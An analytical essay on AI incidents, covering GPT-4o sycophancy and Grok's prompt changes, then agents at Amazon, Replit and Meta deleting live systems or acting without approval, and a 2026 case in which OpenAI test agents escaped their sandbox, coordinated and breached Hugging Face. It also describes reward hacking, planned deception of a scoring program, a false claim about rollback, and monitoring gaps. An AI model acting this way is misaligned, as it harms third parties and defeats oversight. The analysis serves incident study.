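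Sometimes the fault is in the systems that run a model, not in the model itself. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three overlapping bugs in these systems. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a hidden fault in a compiler, the tool that translates the engineers' code for the chips. Engineers exposed it by removing a workaround they thought they no longer needed.

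These are the same kinds of failure as Cloudflare's and Amazon's. Anthropic had tested the models, but its tests did not detect the decline that users noticed, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems customers were using. Such checks would probably have caught the misdirected requests and the stray characters within days. They might not have prevented the compiler fault, which appeared only under particular conditions, but they should have reduced how long it lasted. Once engineers had fixed the bugs, the model did not need retraining.

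### When the fault is also in the model

GPT-4o's excessive flattery is harder to classify. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model, which then powered ChatGPT. Users soon found that it praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts and anger. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

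OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the favourable results, and later called that the wrong decision.

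A known procedure would probably have prevented this release. OpenAI could have delayed it to investigate the testers' doubts, and could have run tests for sycophancy, which researchers had published years earlier. The trial with a small group of users resembled a staged rollout, but it could not catch this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the metrics looked good.

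Withdrawing the update did not remove sycophancy, however. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had found it in all five AI assistants they tested for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They also found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written flattering answer to a correct one, so training on human preferences can encourage sycophancy even if nobody makes a mistake. Developers know how to measure and reduce it, but not how to eliminate it while still training on people's approval. In a September 2025 guide to their position, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that some of sycophancy's harmful effects had surprised most observers.

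Two incidents involving Grok, a chatbot that xAI operates on the social network X, also illustrate the difference between a lapse and a trait of the model. On May 14, 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had evaded its review process and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. It promised to publish the prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. If this account is accurate, Grok was following the instruction it received, and the person who changed the prompt committed a violation, in Reason's sense, that a routine access control would have stopped.

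In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to code outside the model. The update, which was active for 16 hours, added several instructions, including not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to repeat extremist views from users' posts. The AI Futures Project, a critic, called this an "untested update", but xAI did not. Whatever tests xAI had run, trying the update on hostile posts first was a well-known precaution, and a gradual release would have limited the damage.

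xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. This is true in the sense that the company could stop the posts by removing the instructions. But the instructions did not mention Hitler, and another model might have responded to them with nothing worse than rudeness. The way Grok interpreted them was therefore also a necessary condition. xAI's engineers identified the responsible lines by experiment, removing instructions and observing what changed, which suggests that they could not have predicted the effect by reading them. A known procedure could have caught the behaviour before release, but no known procedure guarantees that a model will interpret every new instruction sensibly.

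### An error that a rollback cannot undo

Some mistakes in training are easy to prevent but very hard to reverse. Anthropic disclosed one in April 2026, in the safety documents for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Before answering, the model writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought, which developers can read for signs that it intends to cheat or deceive. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning, because a model might learn to write harmless-looking thoughts without changing what it does. A technical error gave the code that calculated rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

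The danger was already known. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to hide those plans and often continued to cheat. Anthropic could have prevented its own error with an automatic check that the reward code received only the final answer. Such a check would have been no more unusual than checking the contents of a software package before publishing it.

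The lapse was ordinary, but its consequences were less familiar. Anthropic could correct the code for future training, but it would have to retrain the affected models to remove whatever they had already learned from the error. Nobody knew how to measure reliably how much the error had changed them. Researchers could test whether a model's reasoning matched its actions, but the reasoning would be a poor guide if the training had taught the model to conceal its plans.

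Published accounts like these probably make AI failures look more preventable than they are. A developer can write a convincing postmortem once its engineers have found a bug and fixed it. If a model behaves badly and nobody can find the reason, the company has less to report and may instead describe the behaviour in a long list of known limitations. Companies may also prefer to attribute bad behaviour to a faulty update, because customers will find that more reassuring than an unexplained tendency of the model.

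The boundary between the two kinds of failure can move as engineers learn more. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an example from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers began to use controllers that adjusted themselves to the machinery they ran. Some worked steadily for a long time, suddenly began to swing back and forth, and then became stable again. The information they received during the steady period had varied too little to keep their internal estimates accurate. Designers could not have predicted this "bursting" because it happened only when the controller was running real equipment. Engineers later found ways to reduce it, but the more complex controllers they tried had confusing problems of their own.

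## Who is at fault when an AI agent misuses access it was given?

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, failed for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and software it was working on. According to The Decoder, the newspaper's sources were four people familiar with the matter.

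Amazon published a correction the next day. The company attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and wrote that the same problem could arise with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It added that the interruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it.

The two accounts agree on more than this exchange suggests. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) explains that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error. So the newspaper's sources also thought the permissions were wrong, and Amazon does not deny in its correction that Kiro deleted the environment. They disagree about whether the agent's decision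 counts as a cause, and Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence.

It is unclear whether engineers reviewed Kiro's actions before it took them. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that users configure what it may do. But TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the Financial Times' sources as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention". Both statements could be true if somebody had changed the default, or had approved Kiro's actions without examining them.

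### Could it have happened with any tool?

One way to assess Amazon's claim is to compare what happened with what would have happened if either the actor or the actor's permissions had been different.

| | Permissions broader than intended | Correct permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro acts | The environment disappears and the service fails for 13 hours | Two people must approve the deletion, and probably refuse |
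| An engineer acts | The same failure is possible, but probably much less likely | Two people must approve the deletion, and probably refuse |

If Kiro had had the correct permissions, the service would probably have stayed up, so by this comparison the cause is the access. We can also compare Kiro with a human engineer who had the same excess permissions. If the engineer would have repaired the fault without deleting anything, the service would again have stayed up, and by this comparison the cause is the agent's decision. Both conditions were necessary, as in the falls and diseases that Rothman and Greenland describe.

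Amazon is right that a person could have done the same. The Cloudflare employee who disabled a whole storage gateway in February 2025 did something very similar by hand. Engineers routinely delete and rebuild test environments, and one of them could mistake a live environment for a test one. Amazon's claim about "any developer tool" is weaker. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if its author wrote that step or somebody supplied the wrong target, so a person would have made the decision or the slip. According to the Financial Times, nobody asked Kiro for a deletion.

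"Could occur" is also a claim about what is possible, but managers need to know how likely it is. Suppose that an agent with excess permissions wrongly deletes a live environment once in 1,000 tasks, and an engineer once in 100,000. Over 10,000 tasks a year, the agent would cause about ten outages and the engineer about one every ten years. Either could cause an outage, but it would be misleading to call the agent's involvement a coincidence. Amazon's description would be fair if the two rates were equal, but it has not published such rates. It would also help to know how long engineers had held the misconfigured role before Kiro used it. Months of human use without an accident would be weak evidence that using the agent made an accident more likely.

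Which comparison is useful depends on what a person can change. The first is useful to an administrator who controls permissions but not the model, and the second to a manager deciding whether to give a task to an agent or an engineer. The team that develops Kiro should make a third comparison, between this agent and a better one with the same excess permissions. Amazon employs all of these people, so it had reason to examine every condition as well as the one it named.

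### What the remedies suggest

After the interruption, Amazon required peer review for production access, meaning access to the systems customers use. This fits the company's account, since the rule applies whichever tool an engineer uses. But a company that did not trust an agent to work alone on a live system would also require review, so the rule does not settle the dispute. How much review would have helped depends on what the reviewer sees, since a colleague who approves an engineer's request for access may never see the command an agent later runs with it.

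A similar dispute followed failures of Amazon's retail site in early 2026, when customers could not check out or see prices. Fortune (2026) reported on March 11 that Amazon's senior vice president for e-commerce services planned to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. A week later, Fortune (2026) described internal documents that had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss the document. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI. It again attributed that incident to user error, and said its systems had allowed the effects to spread too far.

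A rule aimed specifically at AI-assisted changes suggests that AI was more than incidental, but it is weak evidence. Managers might adopt such a rule because AI lets engineers submit many more changes, even if each is no riskier than before. The deleted reference is also weak evidence, since an editor might remove a claim because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

These disagreements affect incident statistics. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives both accounts of the Kiro outage, but its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause and files the incident under "lack of capability or robustness". An analyst who relied on Amazon's statement would count the same outage as human error.

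### A framework for agent incidents

Investigators can record several causes without choosing between the person and the machine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to do this. It draws on aviation methods that trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error, and it sorts the causes of an agent incident into three groups.

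System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from job to job. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools and checks what passes between them. Contextual factors are specific to a job and cover how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it received. Excessive access to tools is a contextual factor.

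Cognitive errors are the flaws in the agent's behaviour that lead most directly to the harm, and they arise from the other two groups. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. They use these terms to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

Applied to the Kiro case, the framework separates what outsiders know from what they would have to find out.

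| Group | What the published accounts establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Kiro asks for authorisation by default | How its training and system prompt treat destructive commands |
| Contextual factors | The role gave more access than intended | What the engineers asked for, and whether Kiro had information that the environment was live |
| Cognitive errors | Kiro reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment | Why it did so |

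The last gap matters most because the remedy depends on which kind of failure occurred. Kiro might have missed the signs that customers were using the environment (a failure of observation), or processed those signs without connecting them to an outage (a failure of understanding). It might have recognised the outage and still ranked a rebuild as the best option (a failure of decision-making), or it might have been trying to delete a different environment (a failure of execution). A clear label on live systems could fix a failure of observation but not a failure of decision-making, which comes closest to misalignment.

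An investigator would need the agent's activity log to tell these apart, including its instructions, its commands and any reasoning it wrote out. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep such logs and show them to investigators on request, but they caution that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or had distinguished them and complied anyway.

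Ezell and colleagues' framework lacks a group for the management of the company that uses the agent, although the aviation system they cite has separate levels for supervision and organisational influences. According to TechRadar, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week. Such a target could encourage engineers to hand over work that they would otherwise do themselves. Nobody has shown that it did so here, but an investigator should check, and one who used only the framework's three groups might not.

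### When the company accepts the fault

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, an order to make no changes, but the agent deleted the application's production database. SaaStr later wrote that it had warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change the code.

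The Replit case resembles the Kiro case, since an agent had the power to alter a live system and used it destructively. Replit could have blamed the user, who had not checked which database the agent was connected to. In its own account, SaaStr asked whether it was at fault ("Our fault?") and said it had never imagined that the preview and the live application shared one database. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). NDTV reported that he also promised a refund and a postmortem.

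The responses may have differed partly because Replit's user was a customer with a large audience, while Amazon's was an employee. A better reason to treat the two cases differently is that Replit's design put development work and live data in the same place, and a customer without engineering training had little chance of noticing this.

By the comparison test, there are again two causes: the shared database and the agent's conduct. With separate databases, the agent would have destroyed only development data. A human contractor with the same access and eleven warnings would very probably have left the database alone. If the contractor had destroyed the data anyway, most people would have called it a violation by the contractor, in Reason's sense, rather than an error by the client.

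The warnings failed because they were only instructions, which don't restrict an agent's access. Training makes a model likely to follow instructions, but its output also depends on everything else it has read during the task. A database that grants an agent read-only access will reject a deletion whatever the model outputs. Replit's fixes relied on access controls. It separated the development and production databases, and, according to its current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

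Those measures would not have prevented another failure in the same incident. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back, but he later recovered it himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost data he could have saved. Ordinary tools also give misleading error messages, but they seldom advise users on what to do after an accident. Amazon's comparison with "any developer tool" leaves out this kind of risk.

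### When a person carries out the agent's advice

In the incident at Meta in March 2026, an employee followed wrong advice from an in-house AI agent, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data that they were not authorised to view. The agent did not change the system itself. An engineer had used it to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

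Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, placed the responsibility on the engineer who acted on the agent's advice. According to Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, Clayton said that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response", and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer had known better or made other checks.

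That last claim is probably true, but other changes could have prevented the incident too. Posting on the forum was itself an action, and nobody had approved it. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer who asked for it, that engineer might have caught the error. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) quotes The Verge as saying that a human colleague could have given the same bad advice but might have tested it first. The quoted passage also says that the engineer may have been planning to post the answer anyway, in which case the missing approval made less difference.

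Meta's internal report mentioned further, unspecified issues behind the breach, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. One engineer's change should not be enough to open sensitive data to colleagues for two hours. Meta's systems probably had a latent condition that allowed this, and bad advice from any source could have caused the same incident.

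Restricting the agent's permissions would have done less to prevent this incident than the other two. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, pointed out in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access, only "a human to trust its output". In effect, it reached the data through an employee's permissions. A company can withdraw an agent's right to delete databases, but it cannot easily stop employees from following the advice they use the agent to get.

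### Blame for the nearest person

Critics see in these statements a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the people inside, while the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame for a failure that the operator had limited control over.

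One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall from which they did not recover. They made errors, but automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to this crew suddenly, with confusing readings. She argued that public accounts concentrated on the pilots and gave too little weight to these conditions.

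Meta's statement fits this pattern most closely, because it singles out one engineer and describes the agent as having done almost nothing. But the engineer had more control than the pilots of Flight 447, since the source of the advice was clear and no reported emergency ruled out a check. Amazon's statement fits less well because it names no individual, and the person who misconfigured the role may not have been the one who used Kiro. Still, the phrase "not AI" protects a product that Amazon sells. Replit's response does not fit, because the company accepted the fault.

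Elish's concept gives investigators a reason to compare how much control a person had with how much blame they received, but it does not show that the person is innocent.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper on industrial plants and aircraft, explains why the person supervising a machine often has less control than it seems. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate, which tends to be the hardest part. They also ask the operator to monitor the machine, but she cited research showing that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. The operator's skill also declines from lack of practice. If the machine makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more information, the operator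 can judge only whether its output looks acceptable.

Approving an agent's actions raises similar problems. Suppose an agent asks an engineer to approve 200 actions a day, and one in 1,000 would cause damage. The engineer should stop about one action a week. If a better agent makes only one such request in 100,000, the engineer will go about two working years between them and will have good reason to expect the next request to be harmless. An engineer who approves the damaging one has made an error, but the arrangement made that error likely.

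Human review can still be worthwhile. If the engineer approved everything, the better agent would do a hundredth of the damage at the same volume of work. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is for continuous watching, whereas someone reviewing code can take breaks and run tests. A company that asks for approval of every command will use up its reviewers' attention on harmless ones. Review works better when it is rare and reserved for important requests, such as permission to delete a live system.

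### Does whoever grants access remain responsible?

The main reply to Elish is that an agent has only the access somebody gave it, and that whoever gave it that access remains responsible for how the agent uses it. A company can't discipline an agent or recover money from it. If an agent's decisions reduced the responsibility of the people who gave it access, companies could lower their own responsibility by supervising their agents less. The people who grant access also have the best opportunity to limit the damage. They can ask whether they could accept the worst thing an agent's permissions allow, which doesn't require predicting what it will do.

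This is a strong argument, and it agrees with Elish on most points, since the person who grants access is often not the person nearest the failure. In the Replit case, the company connected the agent to the live database. At Meta, somebody had let an agent post on a forum where engineers look for instructions. At Amazon, responsibility could fall on whoever misconfigured the role, whoever ran Kiro with it, and the managers who had allowed production access without peer review. The label "user error" does not show which of them was at fault. How courts and regulators should divide liability among them is a separate question.

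The argument holds only if the people who grant access know what they are granting. An engineer who starts an agent may not know that it will inherit all of the engineer's permissions. If the vendor chose that default and explained it poorly, the vendor granted part of the access. Refusing every dangerous permission would also leave an agent unable to do most work, since an agent that can repair a database can usually damage it.

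Responsibility for the access also does not explain the agent's decision. A manager who gives an untrained employee the keys to a warehouse may be fully responsible for the resulting damage, but the employee still needs training. Similarly, Amazon could accept full responsibility for Kiro's permissions and still need to find out why the agent deleted a live environment, because its next mistake may fall within permissions that everyone considers correct. Blaming whoever granted the access is least convincing when an agent obtains access that nobody meant to give it, as some agents did in 2026 when they left their test environments.

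## Were the AI break-ins of 2026 human failures or AI failures?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had meant to give them internet access, let alone access to another company's systems. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June, but the tests continued. The agents also broke the rules of their task, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task's scope. Some commentators therefore describe the incident as a failure by OpenAI, and others as a case of AI going rogue.

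Most of the evidence comes from three accounts. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew who had attacked it. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report that traces events back to April. The same day, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which concentrates on the week of the attack.

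### From notes in May to a break-in in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but could install software through a shared internal service. They used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face by using login credentials that other people had left exposed online and exploiting weaknesses in how the company processed uploaded datasets.

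OpenAI's timeline shows what the agents did at each stage and how the company responded.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training left notes on the shared service, asking other agents for missing files | No reported response |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access at around this time |
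| June 26–27 | Agents taking ExploitGym gained an administrator's control of the service | Responders traced an alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents made the service unavailable | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and blocked the known routes |
| July 7–8 | Agents found a new way to the internet and set up a new message board | Staff had resumed the tests on July 7 |
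| July 10–13 | Agents found exposed credentials and broke into Hugging Face | Staff had not yet detected the break-in |
| July 19–20 | Agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | Staff followed up an alert, stopped the tests and connected them with Hugging Face |

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the July message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

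OpenAI learned of its part in the attack almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. The two companies had been investigating the same incident separately. Until then, Hugging Face had assumed that an outside attacker was running either a hosted model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open model that had none, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

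The victim's records would therefore look much like those of an ordinary cyberattack. An analyst using Verizon's categories would probably classify the breach as hacking, and the stolen logins would also put it in the "human element" category. Neither label would show that the breach came from a test that another company had lost control of.

### What OpenAI's staff could have done differently

The earliest missed opportunity came in late May. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew by then that models under test were using a software flaw to reach the open internet. The company has accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

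Whether acting in May would have prevented the attack depends on what staff did. OpenAI blocked the known routes on July 5 and 6, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. A similar repair in May might only have postponed the problem. But the research model was still in training while the message board and the internet route were open, and OpenAI notes that the agents that built July's board came from that training. If staff had halted the training in May and asked why agents were leaving each other notes, they would have had a much better chance of preventing the attack.

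The response to the June 27 alert is harder to excuse. Responders investigated and established that agents taking a hacking test were using an internal service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff still advised that the test could continue, and OpenAI has not explained why. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that hindsight can make a vague signal look obvious, but this signal was no longer vague when staff gave that advice.

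But stopping that test would not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to new runs launched after July 7. The attack depended more directly on the decision to resume testing. By then, responders had found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Some of its employees had known about the board since at least June 27, so either the information did not reach the leaders or nobody explained what it meant. In Reason's terms, either failure is a latent condition in how the company passed on warnings.

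OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, including classifiers (automatic filters that detect dangerous requests and answers) and a reviewing model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them. The classifiers would almost certainly have prevented the attack, because they would have flagged the test itself. But a company can't measure how well a model hacks while a filter blocks the hacking, so removing the classifiers was defensible. Relying on a sandbox to contain the model afterward was much harder to defend.

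The other safeguards might not have been enough. OpenAI later found that its production software and standing instructions could reduce the rate at which a model compromised systems during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. This is only a rough guide, since most agents joined an attack that others had already begun, and seven agents might never have started one. But a single agent found both the working credentials and the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers.

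The break-in probably also required gaps in monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring the reasoning of its own engineers' programming agents and had paid less attention to training and testing. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a similar account from Reuters, whose sources said models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this may be optimistic because the company expanded the monitoring after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert of June 27 had reached people two weeks before the attack.

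Poor monitoring also contributed, more clearly, to the break-ins at OpenAI itself. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, but OpenAI did not begin stopping its tests until July 19. In the meantime, agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Faster detection could have prevented most of this, even if it had come too late to protect Hugging Face.

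The test was faulty. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and its creators suspected that many were impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is much better evidence than most incident statistics because it includes the tasks that caused no trouble. It does not prove that all 198 were impossible. Agents with hard tasks also ran for longer, which gave them more time to find the board. But removing the impossible tasks would probably have removed most of the agents' reasons for looking.

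People outside OpenAI also contributed. Hugging Face users had exposed their credentials, and Hugging Face's software had weaknesses that the company has since repaired. The agents used a computer belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a staging point. According to a statement by Modal's chief technology officer, reproduced in Willison (2026), the customer had left the computer open for anyone on the internet to run code on. The agents' route depended on each of these lapses, but fixing any one of them might not have stopped the attack, because hundreds of agents were trying different routes at once.

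Few of these failures are human error in the everyday sense, since nobody seems to have typed the wrong command or forgotten a step. OpenAI's staff switched off the safeguards on purpose, as the test procedure required. If this was an error, it was what Reason called a mistake, meaning that people carried out the plan as intended but the plan was wrong. The advice of June 27 was a judgement call. The weak monitoring, the impossible tasks and the shared service were conditions that had existed for weeks or months before the attack.

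### What the models contributed

The agents contributed most to the break-ins by looking for ways to pass the test from outside it. They had been instructed to solve each task using only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Had they not looked for alternatives, the other factors would not have mattered, because an agent that reported its task as impossible would have had no reason to touch the shared service.

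In a sample of transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined in August, agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was unintended or out of scope. The researchers found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that it was outside the intended scope and then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had written that the models may not even have considered the work cheating, and had quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts contradict the first of these claims.

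An agent's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it acted, but these agents' actions differed in ways that matched what they wrote. One declined to take part, calling the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. Such restraint was rare. The researchers searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what was going on. They found between three and six, and none of them told a human.

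The comparison used for Amazon's Kiro outage shows that the agents' conduct was necessary to the break-ins in the same sense as OpenAI's lapses were. A human security tester given an impossible exercise and the same network would very probably have complained about the exercise. Breaking into another company to get a better mark would have been an extraordinary violation, and most people would have named the tester as a cause, whatever the employer had done wrong. An ordinary script would have failed and stopped.

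The agents made a mistake too. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks without solving them. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each answer, so they set out to deceive it. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents did not need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat. They could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

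The model's persistence made the attack more likely, and that persistence came from human decisions. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board. A model that gave up after an hour might have tried the same things less often and made less progress. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist because customers want agents that can finish long jobs, and for the test it gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow.

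Coordination was certainly necessary for an attack on this scale. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, others copied and extended it, and agents took on separate roles in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage joined in. Coordination also contributed to the initial entry, since the agent that found the working credentials was responding to another agent's request on the board. It is harder to say whether a lone agent would have managed a smaller break-in, though one had already used an exposed Hugging Face login in May while looking for a missing file.

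The agents in this test were supposed to be isolated from one another, and nobody had asked them to work together. They shared information anyway, and some accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. OpenAI attributes this to other training, in which it had rewarded models for cooperating through an official tool.

The review of training records in OpenAI's report shows how difficult it is to separate human failures from AI failures. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the software and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website didn't allow. It took control of the computer, changed the time that way and was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more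 common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

This training was plausibly necessary for the attack, since reward makes a behaviour more likely and the agents in July did much the same as the training had taught them. But a rise in probing during training does not show how the model would have behaved without those rewards. That would require a comparison with a similar model trained on tasks without such loopholes. GPT-5.6 Sol also played a small part in the attack, which suggests at least that the tendency was not limited to one experimental model.

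An analyst could count the faulty rewards as either human or AI failures. They were lapses by the people who designed the training tasks, and they gave the model a disposition that it later acted on without anyone's instruction. The totals for human and AI causes would depend on that choice, as with the joint incidents in the earlier example of errors and software flaws.

### How OpenAI classified the failure

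OpenAI concluded that it needed to fix both its security and the alignment of its models. Its report discusses the lessons for each in separate chapters, and its plans cover training as well as network controls. It describes the agents' search for answers outside the test as reward hacking and the incident as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". By its account, that scenario was a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

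This conclusion is more candid than Amazon's about Kiro, since OpenAI accepts that its models behaved in ways it did not want. The word "outlier" is less convincing. It fits the scale of the attack and the small minority of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents that ever reached the board, but more than half of the agents that got there took part in the attack. The behaviour was not new either, as OpenAI's own timeline shows agents leaving notes, seeking forbidden internet access and using other people's logins in ordinary training runs two months earlier.

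The report is also more thorough about models and networks than about decisions. Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained of a lack of self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing its response to the early signals. Until it publishes that review, outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff lacked information, lacked authority to stop a test, or had seen agents misbehave so often that another case seemed unremarkable. An anonymous employee gave some support to the last explanation, telling TIME, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

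### Similar incidents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted others. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Anthropic and Meta later reported incidents with their own systems. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the evaluations had been misconfigured, and that one of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

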